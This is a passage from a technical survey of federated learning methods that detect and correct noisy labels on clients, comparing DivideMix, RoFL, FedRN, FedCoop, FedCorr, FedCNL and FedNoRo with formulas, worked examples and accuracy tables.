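| CIFAR-100, ρ = 0.8, τ = 0.5 | 71.0 | 38.9 | 44.5 |

With heavy label noise, splitting the data across clients lowered DivideMix's accuracy by 26 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 32 on CIFAR-100, leaving it below plain FedAvg. DivideMix was also much less accurate than FedAvg when every label was correct, so wrong labels cannot fully explain its poor performance.

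### Why DivideMix fails on small clients

Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the small size of the local datasets. In their tests, a CIFAR-10 client had 500 images, about 50 per class, and a CIFAR-100 client had 1,000, about 10 per class. The mixture has only five parameters (two means, two variances and one weight), so 500 losses may well be enough to fit it. The losses themselves are the bigger problem, because a large network can quickly memorise 500 labels, including wrong ones. On a clean client, DivideMix still discards some correct labels, which matters more when the dataset is this small. On a client with a noise level of 0.9, only about 95 of the 500 labels are correct, fewer than ten per class.

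In *FedCoop* (2023), Tam, Li and colleagues observed the overfitting directly by tracking the F-score of loss-based selection on ten clients, using CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise. When each client used its own model's losses, the score fell as training went on. Scores were also low when clients used the global model's losses instead.

Accuracy drops further when each client has only a few classes, although this cannot explain the results in the table above, where every client had all the classes. With ρ = 0.6 and τ = 0.5, the accuracy of per-client DivideMix on CIFAR-10 fell from 72.8% with an even split to 56.7% when clients had an average of three classes each.

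Two other groups got better results from running DivideMix separately on each client. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *FedNoiL*, gave each of 20 clients 500 CIFAR-10 images and symmetric noise rates from 50% to 80%. With classes split evenly, DivideMix reached 76.2% accuracy on pooled data and 61.0% when run per client, while FedAvg never got above 42.2%. With uneven classes and pair flips at rates of 30% to 60%, per-client DivideMix reached only 24.4%, compared with 73.6% on pooled data. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *FedRN*, found that per-client DivideMix beat FedAvg by 16 points when each client held two shards of CIFAR-10, but did slightly worse than FedAvg on a Dirichlet split with the same noise. The three groups used different networks and training schedules, so it remains unclear when per-client DivideMix is better than FedAvg. Both groups that also ran DivideMix on pooled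 data found that it was much less accurate when the data was split across clients.

### A trusted dataset on the server

One way round the shortage of local evidence is to give the server some correctly labelled data. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *FOCUS*, use such a benchmark set to check clients in both directions. The server computes the loss of client $k$'s model on the benchmark set, $LS_k$, and the client computes the loss of the global model on its own data, $LL_k$. Their sum determines the client's credibility $C_k$:

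$$E_k = LS_k + LL_k \qquad C_k = 1 - \frac{e^{\alpha E_k}}{\sum_i e^{\alpha E_i}}$$

where $\alpha$ controls how sharply credibility reacts to the losses. In the next average, the server weights each client by its credibility times its number of samples. Suppose four clients of equal size have $E$ values of 1, 1, 1 and 3, and $\alpha = 1$. The first three then get 30% of the weight each and the last gets 10%.

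This formula suits small federations because the amounts it subtracts from 1 always add up to 1 across all clients. If 40 of 100 clients are equally noisy, each keeps a credibility of at least 0.975 and hardly loses any influence.

Chen and colleagues tested FOCUS only on small federations. In one test, they divided recordings from motion sensors among four clients and randomised the labels of one. FOCUS gave this client much less weight and beat FedAvg's accuracy by 5.82%. The second test used recordings of hand tremors in patients with Parkinson's disease from three hospitals. FOCUS improved accuracy by 7.24% and gave less weight to the lower-tier hospital, where Chen and colleagues expected less experienced doctors to make more mistakes. They took the low weight as a sign of wrong labels, but a hospital with unusual patients could also receive a low weight. Their method assumes that correctly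 labelled client data resembles the benchmark set, and they leave aside cases where it does not.

### Shared class centroids

*Robust Federated Learning with Noisy Labels* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that needs no trusted data, which later papers call RoFL or RFL. Clients and server exchange class centroids. A centroid is the average of the feature vectors that the network computes for the images of one class, just before its final classification.

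1. The server sends the global model and one global centroid per class.
2. The client selects its samples with the lowest losses, as in Co-teaching, and averages their features by recorded class.
3. It blends each average with the global centroid of that class, and the less the two resemble each other, the more the global one counts.
4. It trusts a label if the sample's features are closer to the centroid of the recorded class than to any other.
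5. It trains on trusted labels as they are and replaces the rest with the global model's predictions.
6. It returns its model and centroids, and the server averages both.

RoFL uses the loss only to build the centroids and uses the features to decide which labels to keep. On evenly split CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, 98.0% of the labels that RoFL flagged were wrong, and it found 90.3% of all wrong labels. At 60% noise, these figures were 94.4% and 84.0%. Yang and colleagues set the fraction of low-loss samples using the true noise rate, which would not be known in a real federation.

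At 40% noise, detecting the suspect samples and leaving them out raised accuracy only from 74.5% to 77.8%, while replacing their labels with the global model's predictions raised it to 88.7%. Yang and colleagues also varied the noise rate from 0 to 80% across five groups of clients and got 89.0% accuracy, although Wang and colleagues object that RoFL assumes the same rate on every client.

Uneven class mixes are a more serious problem. Yang and colleagues studied only even splits and say that uneven ones need further study. Kim and colleagues left RoFL out of their detection curves for clients with uneven class mixes because its precision and recall were too low. In Xu and colleagues' tests with an average of three classes per client, RoFL reached 60.7%, below plain FedAvg's 67.8%.

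### Comparing the clients' models

In *Federated Noisy Client Learning*, Tam, Li and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of wrong labels in the models that clients send back. They trained ten clients on CIFAR-10, five of them with 50% symmetric noise, and compared the features each layer produced. The features of clean and noisy clients were similar in the early layers and differed more towards the last layer.

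Fed-NCL scores each client by multiplying its average training loss by the squared distance between its weights and the averaged model's. The server flags clients whose score is more than a set number of standard deviations above the mean. It then averages the models layer by layer, giving less weight to layers far from the global model and penalising the flagged clients. After 60 rounds, clients that the server has flagged often enough replace their labels with the global model's confident predictions. One of the thresholds used was 0.6 standard deviations, which would flag 27% of clients if the scores followed a bell curve, even if every label were correct.

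Fed-NCL did best when clients were either entirely clean or entirely mislabelled. With uneven classes and a 30% chance that a client was noisy, it reached 77.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.5% for FedAvg. When noise rates varied gradually around 40%, its lead shrank to 4 points. Tam and colleagues also tested each half of the score alone. In the 30% setting, loss alone gave 69.0% and distance alone gave 55.6%, barely better than FedAvg. With classes evenly split, distance alone gave 70.9%. Distance probably works poorly with uneven classes because an uneven class mix, like label noise, pulls a client's weights away from the average.

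### Sampling by confidence

Wang and colleagues' FedNoiL uses the global model's confidence in the recorded label, which is high exactly when the loss is low. Each client sums these confidences over its samples and sends the total to the server, which selects clients with probabilities proportional to their totals. Each selected client then draws labelled training samples with probabilities proportional to their confidences, and uses the remaining images as unlabelled data for semi-supervised learning.

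On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise rates of 50% to 80%, 76.2% of the labels that FedNoiL selected were correct, compared with about 35% for random selection, and it selected 79.6% of all the correct labels. Choosing clients by confidence lowered the average noise rate of the participants only from 65.9% to 59.2%. FedNoiL's final accuracy was 74.6%, close to the 76.2% that DivideMix reached on pooled data.

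As with RoFL, the experiment relied on information that a real federation lacks. Wang and colleagues fixed the labelled share at 35% of each client's samples, the average share of correct labels in this setting. The client score also penalises clients that hold rarely seen classes, because the global model will have low confidence even in correct labels from those classes. These clients then take part less often, so the model trains on those classes even less.

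### How FedRN chooses and uses neighbours

Kim and colleagues kept the mixture model but let clients borrow each other's networks to compute the losses. In FedRN, a client that has memorised its own wrong labels can have them checked by models that never trained on them. The models come from its "reliable neighbours", the $k$ clients with the highest reliability score:

$$R(c,n) = \alpha\,\text{Exp}(n) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{Sim}(c,n)$$

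Here $c$ is the client that needs help and $n$ is a possible neighbour. The expertise $\text{Exp}(n)$ is the neighbour's accuracy on its own training labels, rescaled so that the best client gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Because networks fit correct labels first, clients with cleaner data should reach higher accuracy. To compute the similarity $\text{Sim}(c,n)$, each client runs its model on the same random-noise image, and the server takes the cosine similarity of the predicted class probabilities. Models trained on similar classes tend to make similar predictions even for a meaningless image. Kim and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.6.

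After a warm-up with FedAvg, each round has these steps.

1. The server computes the scores from the models and accuracies it received earlier, and sends each selected client the global model and the models of its $k$ neighbours.
2. The client fits a Gaussian mixture to its losses under its own model and picks the samples with a clean probability above 0.5.
3. It trains the final layer of each neighbour's model on these samples for one epoch, to adapt it to the local class mix.
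4. It computes the loss of every sample under each neighbour's model and fits a separate mixture for each model.
5. It averages the clean probabilities from all $k+1$ mixtures, weighted by reliability.
6. It keeps the samples whose average is above 0.5, trains the global model on them and discards the rest.
7. It returns the trained model, its training accuracy and its prediction for the random image.

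With $p_n(x)$ for the clean probability of sample $x$ under model $n$, the average in step 5 is

$$p(\text{clean} \mid x) = \frac{\sum_n R(c,n)\, p_n(x)}{\sum_n R(c,n)}$$

where the sums run over the client itself and its neighbours.

Suppose a noisy client has an expertise of 0.2. Its similarity to itself is 1, so its reliability is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52. Its two neighbours have reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.78. The client has memorised a wrong label, and its own mixture gives that label a clean probability of 0.95, while the neighbours' mixtures give 0.10 and 0.25. The average weighted by reliability is 0.36, so the client discards the sample, which it would have kept if it had used only its own mixture.

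### FedRN's results

Kim and colleagues used 100 clients, ten of them in each round, with noise rates that rose in equal steps from 0 on the first client to 40% or 80% on the last. The "correct labels only" row shows what FedAvg achieves when it trains on exactly the correctly labelled samples. Test accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise was:

| Method | Two shards, 0–40% | Two shards, 0–80% | Dirichlet, 0–40% | Dirichlet, 0–80% |
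|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct labels only | 69.1 | 67.2 | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| FedAvg | 46.4 | 38.7 | 75.9 | 70.6 |
| Co-teaching, per client | 63.2 | 52.7 | 80.0 | 75.4 |
| DivideMix, per client | 62.4 | 58.2 | 74.3 | 72.3 |
| FedRN, two neighbours | 67.6 | 62.9 | 80.3 | 76.5 |

FedRN helped most where the clients had the fewest classes. On the Dirichlet split, it beat Co-teaching by about one point or less. On CIFAR-100 with noise up to 80%, it reached 43.1%, compared with 42.8% for per-client DivideMix. The gain was also modest on a 50-class part of WebVision, where FedRN reached 22.8% and FedAvg reached 20.8%.

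Kim and colleagues count correct labels as positives when they measure detection. With two shards per client, FedRN had the highest precision and recall of the methods they plotted, by up to 0.12 and 0.11 respectively.

Choosing reliable neighbours explains only part of the improvement over Co-teaching. With two random neighbours, accuracy on the two-shard split was 66.8% at the lower noise level and 60.1% at the higher one, still well above Co-teaching. Adapting the final layers mattered more. Without it, accuracy fell from 67.6% to 58.7% at the lower noise level and from 62.9% to 51.4% at the higher one. The unadapted version did best when the server chose neighbours by similarity alone, presumably because a neighbour's model that has mainly learned other classes gives high losses to correct labels.

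Kim and colleagues tested the expertise measure under favourable conditions. They found a correlation of over 0.93 between training accuracy and noise rate, but on a split where every client had two shards. When the number of classes varies between clients, a client with few classes has an easier task and may reach a high training accuracy despite wrong labels.

### How FedCoop differs

FedCoop also borrows models from one or two other clients, which Tam and colleagues call helpers. It sums each sample's losses under the client's own model and the helpers' models, then fits one mixture to the sums. A single model that is confidently wrong can outweigh the others in this sum, whereas each model in FedRN contributes a probability between 0 and 1.

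To slow memorisation, FedCoop computes these losses with a small network, separate from the larger one the federation is training. After ten rounds, the client also compares each image's features with the average features of every class across the federation, and lowers the score of a label if another class fits better. Images with rejected labels remain in use for semi-supervised learning.

Removing one part at a time shows what each contributes to accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise:

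| Version | Even split, 40% noise | Even split, 70% noise | Uneven split, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| full FedCoop | 92.0 | 83.7 | 91.7 |
| without helpers | 89.9 | 63.8 | 88.6 |
| without the small network | 90.4 | 66.9 | 89.2 |
| without the feature check | 86.0 | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| without semi-supervised learning | 72.9 | 37.3 | 74.4 |

Helpers add 20 points under heavy noise but only 3 on the uneven split, where the feature check adds 25. Even though this split was mild, with nine of the ten classes on an average client, losses alone were a poor basis for selection. Tam and colleagues did not include FedRN in their comparison, so their results do not show which way of combining models is better.

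### Privacy, traffic and shared errors

Xu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues warn that class centroids could help someone reconstruct a client's images. In FedCoop, Tam and colleagues reply that an average of deep features describes a category, not a single image. That argument is weakest for uneven data, since a client with only one image of a class would send that image's features. FedRN shares no centroids, and Kim and colleagues consider it as private as ordinary federated learning because the server already has the clients' models. But FedRN also sends clients' models to other clients, who would see only the average model in FedAvg. FedRN's server must also read each model separately, which rules out encryption that reveals only the average.

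In RoFL, centroids added 0.01% to 0.03% to the traffic. FedRN with two neighbours transfers four models per client in each round, twice as many as FedAvg and as many as per-client DivideMix. In FedNoiL, the score is a single number, but every client needs the current global model to compute it, including clients that the server then leaves out.

Using other clients' models to judge labels helps only if those models make different mistakes, which neither FedRN nor FedCoop can verify. FedRN's similarity score favours models that produce the same outputs, and models from two clients with the same labelling errors may do so. FedCoop ranks helpers by their estimated noise rate multiplied by the distance between the models, where a lower value is better. It estimates the noise rate from the helper's own filtered data, so a client that has memorised its errors can look nearly clean and become a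 preferred helper.

Kim and colleagues tested FedRN with pair flips, which can give neighbours the same errors. It did as well as under symmetric noise (68.3% and 67.6% with two shards per client), but no client had more than 40% wrong labels, so correct labels were in the majority on every client. If many clients took their labels from the same faulty program, the neighbours' models could also learn the same wrong label for a class and give it a low loss.

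## Finding noisy clients first and noisy samples second, 2022

FedRN, FedCoop and per-client DivideMix filter the labels of every client, so a client without errors can lose correct labels. FedCorr first looks for noisy clients by fitting a Gaussian mixture to one score from each client. It then searches only the flagged clients' data for mislabelled samples, fitting a separate mixture to the sample losses on each of those clients.

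FedCorr trains in three stages. During pre-processing, it flags clients and samples it suspects are noisy and replaces some of the labels. During fine-tuning, only clients with few suspected errors train the model. In the last stage, all clients train with ordinary FedAvg on the corrected labels. Xu and colleagues used five iterations of pre-processing on CIFAR-10, followed by 500 rounds of fine-tuning and 450 rounds of ordinary training.

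### One iteration of pre-processing

1. The server puts all clients in a random order and sends the global model to the first one.
2. The client trains the model on its own data for five epochs, using mixup. It returns the weights together with its local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) score, a single number that describes how the model's predictions are spread out.
3. The server sends the new weights to the next client, and so on until every client has trained once.
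4. The server adds each client's score to its scores from earlier iterations and fits a two-component Gaussian mixture to the totals. Clients in the component with the higher mean count as noisy.
5. Each noisy client fits a second mixture to the losses of its own samples, which it recorded after its local training, and flags the samples in the high-loss component.
6. The flagged share of its samples becomes the client's estimated noise rate. Clients that the server considers clean get an estimate of 0.
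7. Each noisy client replaces some of its flagged labels with the global model's predictions.

In this stage, FedCorr uses only one client per round instead of averaging several clients' models as FedAvg would, so that client's weights become the global model. Xu and colleagues chose this because averaging several models would lose information about each client's data. Using one client per round also means that each client receives the previous client's unaveraged model, which raises the same privacy concern as FedRN's exchange of models.

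### What the LID score measures

If points are scattered evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle around one of them takes in about four times as many neighbours. In a solid three-dimensional cloud, it takes in about eight times as many. We can therefore calculate the dimension from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance, and LID is this growth rate close to a single point.

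In FedCorr, the points are the model's predictions. With ten classes, the model gives each image ten probabilities, which are the coordinates of a point in ten-dimensional space. A model trained on correct labels is usually confident, so its predictions cluster around ten corners, one per class. Wrong labels move predictions away from the corners in different directions, so the clusters spread into more dimensions. Xu and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found higher LID scores in models trained on wrong labels.

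The estimate for a prediction $x$ uses the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours among the same client's predictions:

$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{r_i}{r_{\max}}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest of the $k$ distances, and Xu and colleagues set $k$ to 20. With four neighbours, distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 give an estimate of 1.4, while distances of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 give 5.8. The second estimate is higher because the distances are more similar, as they tend to be in high dimensions, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. Only the ratios of the distances matter, so a wide cluster and a narrow one of the same shape have the same LID. The client's score is the average LID estimate over all its samples.

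The LID score depends on the client's classes as well as its errors, since a client with images of only three classes has predictions near three corners instead of ten. In *FedNoRo* (2023), Wu, Yu and colleagues found that on class-imbalanced brain scans, as few as 55% of the clients flagged by their LID scores were noisy.

### Why the server adds up the scores

In Xu and colleagues' test on evenly split CIFAR-10, the scores of clean and noisy clients were well separated after the second and third iterations but began to overlap after the fourth. They suggest this happens because the model gradually overfits the wrong labels and because relabelling makes clients with few errors look more like clean ones. Adding up the scores preserves the evidence from earlier iterations. The totals stayed well separated through all five iterations and followed the clients' noise levels more closely than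 single-iteration scores did.

Adding each client's scores across iterations should also reduce the effect of training order. A client near the end of an iteration starts from a better-trained model than one near the beginning, so their scores are not strictly comparable. The server draws a new order for each iteration, so these differences partly average out.

Because a total never goes down, a client whose labels have been corrected keeps its high scores from earlier iterations, and the server may continue to flag it. The client then fits another mixture, which again divides its samples into two groups even if few errors remain.

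### Limits on relabelling

A noisy client replaces only some of its flagged labels at a time. It ranks the flagged samples by their loss under the global model and considers only the fraction $\pi$ with the highest loss. It then replaces a label only if the global model gives its most probable class a probability of at least $\theta$. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, $\pi$ and $\theta$ are both 0.5. For Clothing1M, $\pi$ is 0.8 and $\theta$ is 0.9.

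Suppose a client has 500 images and its mixture model flags 300 of them, giving an estimated noise rate of 0.6. The client considers relabelling the 150 flagged images with the highest losses. If the global model's confidence is high enough for 110 of these, the client replaces their labels and leaves the other 190 flagged labels unchanged until the next iteration.

The limit on rank slows correction but still lets the client remove most errors. If the client flagged exactly its wrong labels each time and every replacement were correct, errors could fall from 300 to 150, then 75, and reach about nine after five iterations. The confidence limit matters most early, when the global model's predictions are least reliable.

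Mistaken replacements are hard to find later. The new label is the one the global model already predicts, so the sample will probably have a low loss, and the next mixture is likely to classify it as clean.

Xu and colleagues also warn that relabelling could reward freeloaders. A client could label its images at random, join the federation and have FedCorr correct the labels, while other clients pay for careful labelling.

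### Restricting noisy clients and fine-tuning on clean ones

During pre-processing, FedCorr also limits how far a noisy client can move the model. Client $k$ minimises

$$L_k = L_{\text{mixup}} + \beta\, \hat{\mu}_k\, \lVert w_k - w \rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{mixup}}$ is the cross-entropy on the blended images, $\hat{\mu}_k$ is the client's estimated noise rate from the previous iteration, $w_k$ stands for its weights and $w$ for those of the global model it received. The last part is the proximal term, which penalises the client for moving away from the global model. With $\beta = 5$, the penalty's coefficient is 3 for a client with an estimated noise rate of 0.6 and 0 for a client classified as clean. All estimates start at 0, so no client is penalised in the first iteration.

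After pre-processing, the server selects only clients whose estimated noise rate is below 0.1 for fine-tuning. A noisy client can qualify if relabelling has removed most of its errors. The server excludes a clean client that it flagged by mistake if the client's own mixture model assigns at least 10% of its samples to the high-loss component.

At the end of fine-tuning, the remaining clients compare their labels with the improved model's predictions. They adopt every prediction that reaches the confidence threshold, this time without a limit based on loss.

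This stage depends on having enough clean clients. Zhong, Zhang and Yuan (2026) argue in *FedCova* that methods of this kind may collapse when there are few clean clients, or when those clients have few samples or classes. In that case, the fine-tuned model may do badly on the classes it has to relabel.

### Accuracy with uneven classes

Xu and colleagues tested three uneven splits of CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, with $\rho = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.5$. The table gives the best test accuracy (%) reached during training, averaged over five trials. FedProx, an existing method for uneven data, adds a proximal term with the same coefficient for every client.

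| Method | $p = 0.7$, $\alpha = 10$ | $p = 0.7$, $\alpha = 1$ | $p = 0.3$, $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 78.9 | 76.0 | 67.8 |
| FedProx | 83.3 | 80.4 | 73.9 |
| RoFL | 79.6 | 72.8 | 60.7 |
| FedCorr | 90.5 | 88.0 | 81.6 |

FedCorr's accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points higher than FedAvg's and 7 to 8 points higher than FedProx's. When clients had an average of three classes instead of seven, FedCorr's accuracy dropped by 9 points, but its lead over FedAvg did not shrink.

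Reporting the best accuracy probably favours FedAvg, whose accuracy often peaks early and then falls as the model memorises wrong labels. In later CIFAR-10 experiments by Peng and colleagues, FedAvg peaked at 80.3% and ended at 72.8%.

On Clothing1M, where the errors are real, the advantage was much smaller. FedCorr reached 72.6%, compared with 71.4% for FedProx and 70.5% for FedAvg.

### What produced the gains

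Xu and colleagues also removed one part of FedCorr at a time, using evenly split CIFAR-10. Test accuracy (%) was:

| Version | No wrong labels | $\rho = 0.8$, $\tau = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| full FedCorr | 93.8 | 90.6 |
| without label correction | 92.9 | 88.8 |
| without the proximal term | 93.4 | 88.7 |
| without the last stage | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| without fine-tuning | 92.7 | 83.8 |
| without mixup | 90.6 | 83.3 |
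| without the small client fraction | 86.1 | 72.7 |
| FedAvg | 93.1 | 72.0 |

Under heavy noise, label correction raised accuracy by only 1.8 points, while mixup raised it by 7.3. Training one client at a time during pre-processing made the largest difference. Without it, accuracy fell by 17.9 points, almost to the level of plain FedAvg.

Even when every label was correct, removing the small client fraction lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, to well below FedAvg's. This may be partly because the global model trains faster when clients update it one after another. With no wrong labels, FedCorr needed 150 client updates to reach 80% accuracy, compared with 370 for FedAvg. If ten clients train in parallel, an iteration has only ten rounds, so the first relabelling uses a much less trained model and may replace many correct labels. The small fraction could also improve the LID scores, as Xu and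 colleagues intended. The experiment removed only one part at a time, so it cannot separate these explanations.

The results for the last two stages give better evidence that finding clean clients helped. Under heavy noise, skipping fine-tuning, which accounts for 5,000 of the 10,000 client updates, lowered accuracy by 6.8 points. Skipping the last stage, which accounts for 4,500, lowered it by only 1.6 points. With no wrong labels, the two drops were similar, at 1.1 and 0.7 points. Training on the selected clients therefore helped more than a similar amount of training on all clients, but only when some labels were wrong. The relabelling at the end of fine-tuning can explain only part of the difference, since removing all relabelling lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

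Xu and colleagues noticed that FedCorr did slightly better with some noise (94.2% at $\rho = 0.4$ and $\tau = 0.5$) than with none, and suggested that relabelling had introduced errors into clean data. Their figures don't support this explanation, because accuracy with clean labels was even lower without relabelling, and was still below the 93.6% reached with some noise.

### Why final accuracy does not measure detection

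As with DivideMix, FedCorr's final accuracy depends on much more than detection. Such a system can therefore be accurate even with a poor detector, and improving the detector may hardly change its accuracy.

Peng and colleagues simulated 20 clients, all with about 40% wrong labels, so the client-level search had no clean group to find. FedCorr still finished training with higher accuracy than FedAvg, at 76.0% versus 72.8% on CIFAR-10 and 51.8% versus 40.7% on CIFAR-100.

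FedCorr's gains were not reliable. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 6.6 points over three runs. Accuracy was 78.1% with 50 clients but 49.2% with ten, where the standard deviation was 14.6 points. Ten totals are very few for fitting a mixture with five parameters, but Peng and colleagues also drew new class splits and errors for each number of clients, which may have affected the results. On brain scans, FedCorr did worse than FedAvg, with an average recall across classes of 23.4% compared with 26.7%.

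Xu and colleagues checked detection directly only on an even split of CIFAR-10 with $\rho = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.5$. After five iterations, most clean clients had an estimated noise rate of exactly zero, and the mixtures on noisy clients produced few false positives. They did not publish the same check for uneven splits, so the 81.6% in the hardest setting does not show whether FedCorr found the right clients there.

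The paper's method of adding label noise may also have made the noisy clients easier to find. Because it draws replacement labels from all ten classes, a client with images of only three classes has labels from all ten if it is noisy, but from only three if it is clean. This difference should increase the spread of the noisy client's predictions. It would disappear if annotators confused only the classes they see.

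### How errors pass from clients to samples

If the server misses a noisy client, that client does not fit a mixture to its losses, so none of its wrong labels are flagged. Its estimated noise rate is 0, so the proximal term does not restrict it, and it also qualifies for fine-tuning. The server fits a new mixture in every iteration and may still identify the client later, but the client's low scores from earlier iterations remain in its total.

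In the earlier example with ten clients, the detector flagged four and missed client 3. If FedCorr flagged the same four and they stayed above the 0.1 threshold, the other six clients would take part in fine-tuning. About 8% of their 30,000 labels would be wrong, all on client 3. The resulting model would relabel the data on the four flagged clients, including client 1, whose labels were all correct.

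Sample recall over the whole federation is the product of two shares:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{wrong labels on flagged clients}}{\text{all wrong labels}} \times \frac{\text{wrong labels flagged}}{\text{wrong labels on flagged clients}}$$

In the example, this is 0.82 × 0.86 = 0.70. The first share depends on the server's mixture and the second on the clients' own mixtures. Reporting only the product would hide which share needs improvement.

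Separate measurements are also useful because differences between clients, such as in class mix, can distort only the comparison across clients. *Different Corruptions, Different Signals* (2026) therefore scores detection both across clients and within a single corrupted client.

### Clients that join late

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that FedCorr does not handle clients that join partway through training. Such a client's total includes fewer scores, so the server may classify it as clean no matter how many of its labels are wrong.

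Suppose clean clients score about 4 per iteration and noisy clients about 7. After five iterations, their totals are about 20 and 35. A noisy client that joins for the last two iterations has a total of about 14, which is lower than a clean client's total.

Dividing each total by the number of iterations would solve the problem in this example. In practice, scores also change as training progresses, so an average over two late iterations may not be comparable with an average over all five. FedCorr computes LID scores only during pre-processing, so clients that join later have no score and would need a separate test.

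### FedCNL and machine faults

*Curriculum-based Federated Learning for Machine Fault Diagnosis with Noisy Labels* (Sun, Yan and colleagues) later kept the two-level search but replaced the LID score with the client's average training loss. Its method, FedCNL, is designed for companies that want to train a shared model to recognise faults from machine vibrations.

1. All clients train with FedAvg and mixup for 20 rounds. In the last of these, each client also sends its average training loss.
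2. The server fits a Gaussian mixture to these averages and classifies the clients in the higher component as noisy.
3. Each noisy client computes the loss of every sample under the global model and fits a second mixture.
4. Only the clean clients train, for 60 rounds.
5. The noisy clients join with the samples that their mixtures classify as clean.
6. Finally, all samples are used. Noisy clients correct their training targets with the mixture's probabilities, as in Arazo and colleagues' method.

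Moving gradually from easy to difficult material is called curriculum learning. Unlike FedCorr, FedCNL never permanently replaces a label. The noisy clients fit new mixtures in every round of the final stage, so the targets can change as the model improves.

Sun and colleagues tested FedCNL on recordings from damaged bearings and from a gearbox with bearing and gear faults, divided among ten clients. The vibrations came from real machines, but the label errors were simulated with Xu and colleagues' recipe. On the gearbox data, with $\rho = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.5$, test accuracies (%) were:

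| Method | Even split | Dirichlet, α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg with mixup | 80.6 | 63.8 | 59.4 | 44.2 |
| FedCorr | 96.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 | 31.8 |
| FedCNL | 97.3 | 79.2 | 74.5 | 54.6 |

FedCorr nearly matched FedCNL on the even split but fell below FedAvg with mixup on all three uneven ones. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and no wrong labels, it reached 49.4%, while plain FedAvg reached 90.4%. Sun and colleagues suggest that FedCorr misidentified the noisy clients in the more uneven settings and then made incorrect corrections. That would fit the result with clean labels, where any flagged client was a false alarm, but they did not report how many clients FedCorr classified correctly.

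To compare the two client scores, they replaced LID with the average loss inside FedCorr. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 5.1 points across all eight settings they tested. They conclude that the loss identifies noisy clients better, although most of the gains were within the variation between runs. The choice of score accounts for little of FedCNL's lead over FedCorr. On the gearbox data with $\alpha = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the change raised FedCorr's accuracy from 59.7% to 62.9%, still 16 points below FedCNL.

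The gradual use of noisy data contributed more. In the same setting, training only on the clients classified as clean gave 66.9%. Adding the noisy clients' samples that were classified as clean raised this to 70.4%, and then adding all the remaining samples raised it to 79.2%. Using all the data immediately after the warm-up gave 71.8%.

Sun and colleagues argue that uneven data distorts LID scores more than losses, because losses come directly from training on the labels. But uneven data also distorts a client's average loss, because rarely seen classes raise it.

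## Comparing clients class by class, from 2023

FedCorr and FedCNL both reduce each client to one number, which depends on the client's classes as well as its label errors, so they can rank clients in the wrong order. Suppose several hospitals train a model to classify scans as healthy, which is common, or malignant, which is rare. After the warm-up, correctly labelled healthy scans have a loss of 0.3. Correctly labelled malignant scans have a loss of 1.6, because the model has seen few of them, and mislabelled scans have a loss of 2.5. Hospital A has equal numbers of both kinds of scan and makes no errors. Hospital B has only healthy scans but labels 20% of them as malignant.

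| Hospital | Average loss, all scans | Recorded as healthy | Recorded as malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (clean) | 0.95 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| B (noisy) | 0.74 | 0.3 | 2.5 |

If the server compared the hospitals by overall average loss, it would flag the clean hospital as the noisy one. Comparing the average loss for each class corrects this, because the two hospitals have equal losses on scans recorded as healthy, while B, the noisy hospital, has the higher loss on scans recorded as malignant.

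Wu and colleagues compare clients by these separate averages in their method, FedNoRo. They also point out that the loss on a mislabelled sample depends on which wrong label it received. Because the model tends to predict the common class, a benign case recorded as healthy has a much lower loss than one recorded as malignant. Two hospitals with the same noise rate can therefore have quite different average losses.

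### How FedNoRo finds noisy clients

1. The clients train a global model with FedAvg and logit adjustment, for 10 rounds on brain scans or 20 on skin images.
2. Each client computes the global model's average loss on its own data, separately for each recorded class. It sends these averages to the server as its per-class loss vector.
3. If a client has no samples of a class, the server fills the gap with the lowest average that any client has for that class.
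4. The server rescales the values for each class so that they run from 0 to 1.
5. It fits a two-component Gaussian mixture to the vectors, one per client. Clients in the component whose mean lies further from zero count as noisy.

Logits are a network's outputs before it converts them into probabilities. In logit adjustment, each client adds $\ln \pi_c$ to the logit of class $c$ during training, where $\pi_c$ is that class's share of the client's labels. Suppose 90% of a client's labels are healthy and 10% malignant. If the unadjusted logits are equal, the adjusted probabilities are already 90% and 10%, so the network doesn't need to learn a preference for the common class. The unadjusted logit for malignant must exceed the one for healthy by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ to give a malignant scan even a 50% probability of being malignant, so training pushes the network harder towards recognising malignant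 scans.

Logit adjustment compensates for how often each class occurs, but a rare class still offers fewer examples to learn from. Its losses therefore tend to stay higher, which is why FedNoRo also separates the classes and rescales them. For client $i$ and class $c$, the rescaled value is

$$\tilde{\ell}_i^{\,c} = \frac{\ell_i^{\,c} - \min_j \ell_j^{\,c}}{\max_j \ell_j^{\,c} - \min_j \ell_j^{\,c}}$$

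where $\ell_i^{\,c}$ is the client's average loss for the class, and the minimum and maximum run over all clients. Adding three more hospitals to the example gives:

| Hospital | Healthy | Malignant | Healthy, rescaled | Malignant, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (clean) | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B (noisy) | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C (clean) | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| D (clean, no malignant scans) | 0.3 | filled with 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
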